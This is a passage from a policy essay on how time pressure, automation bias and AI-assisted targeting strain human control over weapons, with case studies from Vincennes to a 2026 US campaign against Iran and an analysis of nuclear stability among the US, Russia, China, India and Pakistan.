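RAND concluded from its game that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones. One possible reason is that sending people into danger shows that a government cares about the outcome. Losing an uncrewed weapon may create less pressure to retaliate, though, because nobody is killed.

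*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested this with national security professionals. Every group faced the same crisis, in which an aircraft was shot down, but some groups lost a drone and others lost a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, as Lin-Greenberg explains in War on the Rocks. Lin-Greenberg also checked the findings with a survey experiment. Because the groups differed only in the type of aircraft, these games are better evidence of cause and effect than RAND's single game.

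A real incident followed the same pattern. On 20 June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone, and no wider war followed. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes this to the drone having no crew. That may be right, but one case cannot show what would have happened if Iran had killed a pilot.

Lin-Greenberg argues that drones help limit escalation but also lead states to use force more often. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), likewise warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky.

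Using drones instead of crewed aircraft makes war less likely only if governments don't treat the lower risk of each clash as a reason to fight much more often. Suppose each clash has a 4% chance of starting a war if it involves crewed aircraft and a 1% chance if it involves drones. Ten crewed clashes then carry a total risk of about 34%. Thirty drone clashes carry a total risk of about 26%, but fifty carry about 40%. India and Pakistan, which both used drones in May 2025, face this trade-off.

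Lin-Greenberg's results are compatible with human control, because the drones in the wargames were remotely piloted. These drones had a calming effect because nobody was on board, and a person on the ground could still make the decisions. An autonomous drone would have the same advantage if an enemy shot it down. But if such a drone killed someone, the other side would have a death to avenge and no reliable way to tell whether anyone had intended it.

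## What time pressure does to human control

All four premises depend on a person having the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. In a crisis that person may have only minutes or seconds, and their approval can become a formality without anybody changing the rules.

### A time budget

Suppose a missile will land 300 seconds after launch, and the government under attack wants to answer before it does. Its sensors need 60 seconds to detect the launch. Officers need 90 seconds to assess whether it is real and 60 to reach the leaders and brief them. The order to retaliate needs another 60 seconds to reach the forces and take effect. The time left to decide is

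300 − 60 − 90 − 60 − 60 = 30 seconds.

These figures are invented, but 30 seconds is close to the time a Pakistani official later said his government had when an Indian missile was heading for Nur Khan air base in May 2025.

If better sensors cut detection to 15 seconds, the leader's time rises from 30 seconds to 75. A 45-second call to a second radar site would use up that gain. Even the longer budget is short by historical standards. In June 1980 American officers took about three minutes to establish that no sensor had detected a missile, twice the time this budget allows for assessment.

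A government warned of a nuclear attack faces a deadline only if it wants to respond before impact. A leader whose forces can survive the attack can wait and retaliate afterwards. The captain of a warship cannot safely wait, because the ship may sink if the missile hits. Deadlines are therefore hardest to escape in conventional air defence, which is also where militaries have the most experience of people deciding in seconds.

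### How control becomes nominal

Human control most obviously becomes nominal when the operator has too little time to intervene. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) give the example of a weapon that picks a target using faulty sensor data and fires before its operator can override it. They also object to labels such as "human in the loop", because a loitering munition may switch between asking for approval and attacking by itself during one mission.

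A person with plenty of time may still lack independent information, and then even an extra hour will not reveal the machine's error.

Refusal can also be too risky. An officer who rejects a true warning may lose the ship, while one who accepts a false warning can say that the system recommended it. An opinion article in the Deccan Herald argues that human control needs a real veto and records that investigators can check afterwards. Such records could protect an officer who refused for good reasons or expose one who approved everything.

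The officer stops an error only if all three conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose that when the machine makes an error, the officer has an 80% chance of having enough time to examine it, then an 80% chance of having information that would reveal it, and an 80% chance of refusing after seeing it. The officer stops 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of errors. If a crisis cuts the first probability to 10%, the officer stops about 6%, even though the rules still require a person to approve every attack.

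### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. An adviser then made a recommendation, and the person could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI, how well tested it was, and whether it was right.

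People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity seems to make people trust AI too readily. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave people less time and also hid more features, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase was due to time pressure.

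Military personnel, not the public, operate air defences. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original public sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser had been well tested, which made little difference to the public.

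Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice much more often, in about 45% of trials. This figure is hard to interpret. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the number of trials almost exactly matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. If they counted all of those rounds, a person who was right from the start and kept that answer was counted as rejecting the AI.

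The comparison suggests that military education can reduce automation bias, though the cadets differed from the public in other ways and answered three years later. The experiment tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on bad advice. It did not test failing to act because the machine has raised no alarm, which may matter more when software prepares long lists of targets.

People can become less watchful as machines improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varies. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and its operator catches half, leaving 50. Engineers then cut the errors to 10, and the operator, who now rarely sees one, catches only one. Uncaught errors fall from 50 to 9, but the operator contributes almost nothing to that improvement.

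### Vincennes, Patriot and flight 752

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. Captain Will Rogers had it shot down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told Rogers that it was a fighter descending towards them. They expected an attack, and under stress they misread or misreported what the system showed. Kahn and colleagues present the case as one of people rejecting a machine's correct output, but the crew may not have distrusted the system.

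In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. Patriot's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to Britain's Ministry of Defence. They lacked equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. The ministry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

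About ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The software had reported a ballistic missile. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer ordered the crew to ready their launchers, and the system, which was in automatic mode, fired without anyone making a separate decision to shoot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to human and machine failures, made worse by a habit of relying on the automated settings.

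On 8 January 2020 Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attack on bases in Iraq a few hours earlier. An air-defence operator near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The Iranian general in charge of the unit said the operator had ten seconds to decide. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had failed to realign their radar after moving it, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens, judged Iran's explanation incomplete.

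Rogers had more than twenty times as long as the Iranian operator and still made the same kind of mistake, so extra time is not enough. All of these crews were at war or expecting an attack, which made a threatening reading of the evidence more believable. Crews who correctly hold fire rarely make the news, so these disasters cannot show how often people fail under such pressure. They do show that several kinds of failure can still happen when a person is in charge of the trigger.

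### Automatic defence against missiles

Many states that want human control over weapons still accept automatic defence against incoming missiles, mainly because there is so little time to respond. If a ship's radar detects a low-flying missile 25 km away and the missile travels at 800 metres per second, the crew have about 31 seconds. If four missiles arrive together, they have less than eight seconds for each. Requiring a person to approve every shot would often mean losing the ship.

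The target also matters, because a missile has no crew and the enemy has already chosen to fire it. The defence covers a small area around a ship or base, and a crew can supervise it and switch it off. The US directive on autonomy in weapons therefore exempts such supervised systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. Automatic defence can also steady a crisis, because a captain who trusts it has less reason to shoot first at a ship or aircraft that might be about to attack.

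The exception becomes dangerous when the system may fire at something other than a missile. Both Patriot accidents began when software misclassified an aircraft as a missile. In a crisis, shooting down a rival's patrol aircraft could be the first lethal act.

Crises also bring more aircraft close to the defences. Suppose a system wrongly fires on one in 10,000 of the aircraft that pass within range. With five aircraft a day, the chance of at least one accident in a month is about 1.5%. With 100 a day, it is about 26%, even though the system's accuracy has not changed.

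A battery labelled "defensive" may also have the range to cover part of a neighbour's airspace, and a "defensive" system that automatically fires back at the launcher is attacking a place where there are people. Governments may also use automatic settings to send a message, as players did in RAND's wargame. A narrower exception would permit automatic fire only at uncrewed objects on course to hit the defended ship or base, and require a person's approval for anything that might be an aircraft. But this rule relies on software to tell the two apart, which it failed to do in 2003.

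### AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

Defenders against a missile have little time because the enemy has already fired. An attacker can usually choose when to strike, so any shortage of time is partly self-inflicted. The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 shows how an attacker can create such a shortage even when humans approve the strikes.

The US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data. It can list targets by type, rank them by importance and suggest which unit should attack each one.

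The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that staff in earlier conflicts took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. Accounts differ on what the language model Claude did within Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. If one system both proposes a target and drafts the legal case for striking it, the draft does not give the lawyer who reads it an independent assessment.

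Faster preparation can shorten human review if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets, because each reviewer then has more to approve. Staff could instead spend that time on checking. For example, 20 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day could spend six hours on each target if there were 40 a day, but only about 14 minutes if there were 1,000.

American planners wanted to hit enough targets to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says officials had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor (2026) interviewed for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, called the time operators had for review "exceedingly small". This is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and the evidence that software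 sped up the preparation of target lists is stronger than the evidence of how long people spent on each final approval.

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by 2017, but the military's targeting database still classified it as a military site at the time of the strike. An analyst had noted changes in 2019 in a system not connected to the main database.

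People then had several chances to notice the error, because the site went through a process that normally includes imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, though it is unclear why. If so, they took the absence of a warning as evidence that the information was current, a kind of error that the West Point experiment could not test. Nobody from the military's civilian-protection teams reviewed the site, and the team at the command running the war had shrunk from ten people to one.

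How far AI was to blame is disputed. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Former military officials told Albergotti (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026) that human analysts had missed the changes and that the compound was probably on a list compiled long before the war. AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not released its findings, so much of the story comes from unnamed officials.

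The wrong classification was older than the software, and any number of reviewers could have approved it if they all relied on the same record. The problem was a lack of independent information, which the hurry made harder to correct. The case also weakens the common assumption that the danger of AI targeting lies mainly in an operator having only seconds to press a button. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza. They think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the important choice was the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

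Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the same process could go wrong against a state that does. An outdated record might still list a site as an ordinary missile depot after its owner had begun keeping nuclear warheads there. Lawyers and civilian-protection staff would have no particular reason to notice. Someone would need to check the target list for nuclear forces and their command systems, and have enough time and authority to remove entries.

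### Which remedies work under pressure

**Second confirmation** is valuable when it draws on separate evidence. The US military has an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether commanders used this procedure before the Minab strike. Staff are likely to skip an optional check when they are busiest. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and has reportedly caught some anomalies. The function could work well if it uses outside information such as maps and business listings, but less well if it only rereads the military's own database.

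Confirmation also takes time, and communications fail, so the rules have to specify what operators should do when no answer comes. The Iranian operator was supposed to get permission before firing, but fired when he could not get through. A rule to hold fire in such cases would prevent some disasters, but would also occasionally let a real attack succeed.

**Limits on area and duration** need no decision in the final seconds, because a commander sets them beforehand. Suppose that every hour, one aircraft or vehicle that the software might mistake for a target enters each 100 square kilometres. A weapon that searches 400 square kilometres for six hours will meet 24 of them, while a weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for an hour will meet only one. Short missions also let commanders reconsider regularly as a crisis changes. But limits do not help if a target that is dangerous to attack,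 such as a radar that also watches for nuclear attack, is inside the permitted area.

**Approval before the crisis** lets leaders decide with advice and without a deadline. It works better for prohibitions than for permissions. If a list of places not to attack is out of date, forces usually just miss a chance to hit a legitimate target, but an outdated list of approved targets can lead them to destroy a school. Advance permission to fire also comes close to pre-delegation, because leaders are agreeing to an attack in circumstances they have not yet seen. Governments could reduce the risk by making such permissions expire unless somebody renews them with new evidence.

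**Training** has some experimental support from the West Point results, and Horowitz argues that militaries have strong incentives to train early-warning operators against automation bias. But British investigators found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had been trained to recognise generic threats, not false alarms. Instructors could insert known errors into exercises and count how many the crews catch. This would also show whether officers feel free to refuse. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of operations afterwards, because without those checks a military cannot learn from its mistakes.

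Even perfect training cannot make up for too little time to examine the evidence. In the earlier example, an officer under severe time pressure stopped about 6% of errors. If training made that officer certain to refuse whenever an error was visible, the figure would rise only to 8%. Restoring the time to examine the evidence would raise it from 6% to 51%, but a government can do that in a nuclear crisis only if waiting is not too dangerous.

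## Why human control is not enough when nuclear forces are vulnerable

Waiting is most dangerous for a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons if it waits. Its leader may decide to use them first even with accurate information, enough time to think and full authority to refuse. Human control would then have worked as intended without preventing a nuclear war.

### How a careful leader could decide to strike first

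In the first example of Ellsberg's model, the threshold for pre-emption is 60%, because the government values striking first at −60 and being struck first at −100. Suppose the government then hides its missiles where the enemy cannot find them. Being struck first would still be terrible, but the surviving missiles would give the enemy a strong reason to stop. If this raises the value of being struck first to −65, the threshold rises to 60/65, or about 92%.

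Suppose that officers check every sensor, advisers argue both sides, and the leader concludes that an imminent attack is 70% likely. The leader does better to strike if the country's missiles are vulnerable, but should wait on the same evidence if they are hidden. When missiles are vulnerable, more checking prevents a first strike only if it brings the estimate below 60%, and it will not do that if the enemy is in fact preparing to attack.

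A state with a small arsenal could not disarm a much larger rival, but it might still strike first to make that rival back down. Acton describes a frightened government that fires a few weapons for this purpose. Its leader is gambling that limited use will stop the war while the country still has weapons to threaten with. The sooner the leader expects to lose those weapons, the more attractive the gamble becomes.

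### Finding missiles and submarines

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives two reasons why a disarming first strike is nearly impossible today. An attacker does not know where all the enemy's launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not precise and fast enough to destroy silos before the missiles inside can launch. AI-assisted surveillance could make the launchers and submarines easier to find.

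Large trucks carry and launch mobile missiles, which survive by moving and hiding. Horowitz describes how drones could stay over the areas where the trucks operate while algorithms combine data from many sources quickly enough to follow the trucks in near real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Algorithms could then find faint patterns in the data and suggest where to search.

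How far AI could improve undersea sensing is uncertain. Horowitz doubts that it will make the oceans transparent, because underwater drones are small, have little power and cannot easily communicate. Even monitoring submarines in known passages would take so many sensors that navies would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. But AI could also speed up research on those technologies. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, presents a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would then enter service facing technology fifty years ahead of what its planners expected at the end of its life. This is not a forecast, but navies do plan submarines decades ahead.

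Human control over lethal force does not address the threat that tracking poses to nuclear forces. A drone that follows a missile launcher without attacking it has used no force, so there is nothing for a person to approve. The launcher's owner still has reason to fear that an attack will follow.

### Why tracking a launcher is not the same as destroying it

Once a sensor has found a launcher, someone has to send its position to a weapon, and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher leaves. If the launcher drives at 40 km/h and a ballistic missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads and terrain reduce that area, and sensors that keep tracking the launcher could redirect some weapons in flight. An armed drone overhead that could strike within a minute would have to search less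 than 1.5 square kilometres. Surveillance is therefore most threatening when paired with weapons that can wait nearby.

An attacker also has to destroy nearly every launcher at about the same time. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of finding each one, a 99% chance of still knowing where it is when the weapon arrives, and a 99% chance of destroying it. On average about three survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 5%. If the three chances are 95%, 90% and 90%, about 23 survive on average.

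Recent wars show that attackers have become better at destroying mobile missile launchers but can still leave many intact. American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. Israel did better against Iran in June 2025, when it claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, according to CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*. Israel had prepared for years and smuggled attack drones into Iran. But 120 launchers were only a third of Iran's force, which implies that about 240 were left. Israel could take that risk because Iran had no nuclear warheads.

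Uncertainty about how many missiles would survive an attack leads a cautious attacker to hold back, in case a few survive, but leads a cautious defender to prepare to fire early, in case very few do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even the impression that a rival can locate its nuclear weapons may push a state towards hair-trigger alert. Decoys and false data could reassure the defender, but only if it believes they work.

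### When a conventional attack hits nuclear forces

An enemy can also damage nuclear forces without looking for them, because of their entanglement with conventional forces. Radars that serve both are one weak point, and bases and communications are others:

- **Bases.** SIPRI notes that the United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships. An enemy that bombs their runway to protect its fleet also destroys part of the American nuclear force.
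- **Communications.** A cyberattack on a satellite network might aim to disrupt an army, but the same network might carry nuclear orders. SIPRI warns that the victim could respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

An attack on a relay can cut off nuclear orders even if the attacker did not intend it to. The person who approves the attack can prevent this mistake only if they know that the relay carries those orders. The owner has a reason to keep that secret, because an enemy could use a published list of such relays to choose targets.

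Some attackers may knowingly strike a rival's nuclear forces with conventional weapons. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin, raises the concern that an attacker might expect its victim to hesitate before responding with nuclear weapons, even if the attack had badly damaged the victim's nuclear forces. Such an attack could then look safer than it is.

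The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that attacks on nuclear forces need not lead to nuclear war. Ukraine has used drones against Russia's strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. In Operation Spider Web in 2025, it launched drones from cargo trucks after 18 months of preparation. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, even though CSIS reports expert estimates that the attack may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of its operational strategic bombers.

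Ukraine's raid shows that damage to nuclear forces does not automatically cause nuclear escalation, but Russia had less to fear from Ukraine than from a nuclear-armed attacker. Ukraine could not follow the raid with a nuclear strike, and Russia still had its missiles and submarines. The same raid by a NATO country could have looked like the start of a disarming attack. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drone strikes among the aerospace attacks that could lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

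### Launch on warning and pre-delegation

A government that fears losing its nuclear forces or its command system can try to make sure it decides whether to launch before that happens. Fear of a quick conventional defeat adds to the pressure to decide early. The government can adopt launch on warning, which means deciding in the minutes before an attack lands, or pre-delegation, which means authorizing commanders in advance to act if they lose contact with the capital.

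Both policies can keep people formally in charge. Under launch on warning, a president may still give the order, but has only minutes to decide. SIPRI reports that the national leader alone can order a nuclear strike in France, Russia and the United States, whereas China may require a group to agree. A group gives more people the chance to object, but is harder to assemble in a few minutes.

Pre-delegation increases the number of people who can make a fatal mistake. Suppose ten commanders can each fire independently, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the capital has been destroyed. The chance that at least one does so is almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Requiring two officers to agree lowers this risk.

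Either policy also gives the rival a reason to raise its own alert level, as Schelling's argument about imperfect warning systems predicts. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient, and urges governments to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give the human in the loop more time.

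### Horowitz's argument about confidence

Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to put AI into its nuclear forces in ways that could cause escalation at machine speed. Automation offers speed and endurance but may be unreliable. A government that is sure it can retaliate gains little by accepting that risk, while one that fears a first strike would destroy its ability to retaliate may accept it.

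Horowitz contrasts American officials' lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions with Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. One is Poseidon, an underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might also find automation tempting. Horowitz treats the thesis as an empirical question that the coming years will help answer.

The thesis would be weaker if a state with secure forces automated its launch decisions, or if vulnerable states consistently refused to. Some existing evidence already conflicts with the broader idea that vulnerability leads to haste. For half a century China had a small arsenal, stored its warheads apart from its missiles and made no plans to launch on warning. Defence24's *Launch on warning* explains that Beijing thought the ability to deliver a handful of warheads was enough. Either China was confident despite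 its small arsenal, or low confidence does not always make a government hasty. The United States has kept a launch-on-warning posture for its silo-based missiles even though its submarines are very hard to find.

Russia is also a difficult case, because its arsenal is larger than America's. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in automation to its perceived inferiority in conventional forces, which is different from doubting its ability to retaliate. Horowitz also suggests that autocrats may automate because they distrust their own soldiers. This explanation is hard to separate from vulnerability, because there are only nine nuclear-armed states, and Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies.

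Watching one country change would be a better test. If the thesis is right and China's build-up makes its forces more secure, Beijing should become less interested in risky automation. Researchers would need evidence of China's confidence in its forces that is independent of its choices about automation, or the argument would be circular.

### The United States and Russia

El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* collected the warhead estimates below in November 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases.

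| Country | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 3,700 | About 1,800 | Can launch on warning |
| Russia | About 4,400 | About 1,800 | Can launch on warning |
| China | About 620 | About 34 | Most warheads in storage, part of the missile force on alert |

The United States and Russia have comparatively favourable conditions for human control. A missile launched from one country's territory takes close to 30 minutes to reach the other's, although one launched from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about 10. Both countries have large and varied forces, which SIPRI expects to remain relatively secure despite advances in AI. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has limited those forces since.

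Silo-based missiles are the main source of pressure to launch quickly, because an enemy knows where they are. American planners use "launch under attack" to mean firing these missiles after sensors have detected an attack but before the warheads land. Trinkunas and Lin use the same phrase for the much safer policy of waiting until nuclear strikes have verifiably hit. They suggest that the United States could adopt this policy if it gave up its silo-based missiles and relied on submarines and aircraft. Even now, a president could refuse to launch the silo-based missiles and retaliate later from submarines.

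Waiting may be harder for Russia, whose forces depend more on land-based missiles. The Hudson Institute judges that the United States has a clear lead in the ability to strike strategic targets in Russia and China with conventional precision weapons. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that in a war with NATO, Russia could come to see nuclear use as risky but necessary to preserve the rest of its deterrent, though the analysis does not treat this as inevitable.

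In such a war, human control of conventional weapons could prevent a NATO drone from misidentifying a bomber base as an ordinary airfield. It would also slow the fighting, and both governments could use the extra time because neither would expect to lose its whole arsenal within minutes. But it would not stop a NATO commander from deliberately attacking Iskander launchers that were firing conventional missiles at troops, even though the same launchers can fire nuclear missiles. It also would not remove either side's option to launch on warning.

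### The United States and China

China's arsenal has grown from the low 200s in 2020 to about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. Passing 1,000 by then would require a much faster pace than in 2025, when China added about 20. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues that the size of the arsenal has always followed Chinese leaders' judgement about who their main adversary is, and disputes the common American view that Beijing is racing for parity. SIPRI thinks fear of increasingly autonomous American conventional weapons is probably one of the causes of the buildup.

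More warheads have not yet made China secure. CSIS modelled an American nuclear first strike, and its results suggest that China's ability to retaliate still depends heavily on warning and alert:

- **Silos.** None of today's silo-based missiles would be likely to survive. Even if China filled all its new silos by 2035, only two or three missiles would.
- **Mobile missiles.** Few would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. In the 2030s, a larger force on high alert might keep at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads.
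- **Submarines.** China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times, but they are much noisier than American ones. In a crisis, they would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

These figures depend on uncertain estimates of how often American sensors would find a launcher, and 30 warheads could still devastate American cities. CSIS also explains why such an attack would be very difficult. The United States would have to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia, its conventional cruise missiles could not reach silos deep inside China, and it could not count on controlling the air. But Chinese leaders cannot be sure that these obstacles would stop an American president. Dispersing China's mobile missiles would make them safer but could also look like preparation for an attack.

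China is also building the ability to launch on warning, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". According to Defence24, a July 2025 study by David Logan and Phillip Saunders found that China now has the necessary sensors, forces that can launch within minutes and a command chain that can decide in time. Launching on warning could save China's silo-based missiles, but it exposes the country to the kind of false alarms that troubled the United States and the Soviet Union. China has only three to five early-warning satellites, and the loss of one could leave the system blind. Chinese leaders might then have to decide whether the satellite had broken down or an attack had begun.

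Chinese military researchers worry that AI will make China's nuclear missiles more vulnerable. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one, two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is speculation, and the investigation does not show that AI can already find China's hidden missiles. If tracking improved, though, faster decisions would give mobile launchers less time to move away. A launcher moving at 40 km/h travels 20 km in 30 minutes but only 1 km in 90 seconds.

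Presidents Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons does not limit such tracking. If Horowitz is right, a successful American tracking programme would also give China a reason to automate its forces.

A war over Taiwan would probably involve many uncrewed weapons. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he would fill the Taiwan Strait with them to delay a Chinese invasion. The Heritage Foundation (2026) expects new autonomous warships to enter American and allied fleets in the early 2030s. If people had to approve each attack, a collision or a false sensor reading would be less likely to start a battle between opposing drones. If an attack did happen, each government would also have better evidence that the other had ordered it.

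Human approval would do less to limit danger if the fighting spread to the Chinese mainland. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear warhead or a conventional one for attacking ships, and the launcher may look the same in either case. An American officer reviewing a drone's target could confirm that it was a DF-26 without knowing which warhead it carried. Washington could forbid attacks on these launchers, but China would then keep weapons that can sink aircraft carriers. Requiring a person to approve each attack does not settle whether to allow attacks on the launchers, and a commander who was losing ships would have strong reasons to attack.

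## India and Pakistan: distance, doctrine and growing autonomy

India and Pakistan would also struggle to tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one, and they would have much less time to do it. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists both among the five states whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead, and both air forces fly fighters that can do the same. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, the former Indian diplomat Sood (2026) points out that the United States is far from Russia and China and has no direct territorial dispute with either, and that terrorism is not a constant threat between them. India and Pakistan share a border, have disputed Kashmir since 1947, and have had six crises since they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. All but the first followed attacks by militants in India or Indian-administered Kashmir.

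People carry out these attacks, yet India still has to work out whether Pakistan's government or army ordered them, tolerated them or knew nothing. Requiring human approval for military weapons neither prevents such attacks nor identifies who was behind them. According to *Stability under Pressure*, by the Pakistani scholar Akhtar (2026), India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced in May 2025 that India would no longer distinguish between terrorists and governments accused of supporting them. This policy may discourage governments from sponsoring militants. But it also means India might retaliate in the same way whoever gave the order, so better evidence of Pakistan's intentions would do less to calm a crisis.

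### Distances and flight times

Simple physics gives a rough flight time for a ballistic missile. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile that uses the least energy to cover a distance R takes

t = √(2R/g),

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 km apart, so t = √(2 × 690,000/9.81), or about 375 seconds. The time its motor burns would add to this, while a flatter and faster path could shorten it.

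The last column of the table subtracts 270 seconds for detecting a launch, assessing it, briefing leaders and sending an order. That figure comes from the invented time budget in an earlier example.

| Route | Distance | Flight time | Left to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore to Amritsar | 50 km | 1 min 41 s | None |
| Lahore to New Delhi | 430 km | 4 min 56 s | 26 s |
| Islamabad to New Delhi | 690 km | 6 min 15 s | 1 min 45 s |
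| Karachi to Mumbai | 885 km | 7 min 5 s | 2 min 35 s |

A cruise missile travelling at 900 km/h would take about 29 minutes to fly from Lahore to New Delhi. But it flies low, so radar may not detect it until it is close.

With so little time, neither government could count on making a considered decision to launch on warning. A country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles could not launch within six minutes anyway. The critical nuclear decision therefore comes earlier, when leaders choose whether to assemble warheads and move launchers out of their bases. Once missiles are in the air, air-defence crews make the most urgent decisions.

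Those crews work in crowded airspace. An air-defence missile with a range of more than 50 km can hit an aircraft over Lahore from Amritsar, or over Amritsar from Lahore. A rule that lets software fire automatically at anything in range could therefore apply to aircraft using a neighbour's civilian airport.

### India's doctrine and chain of command

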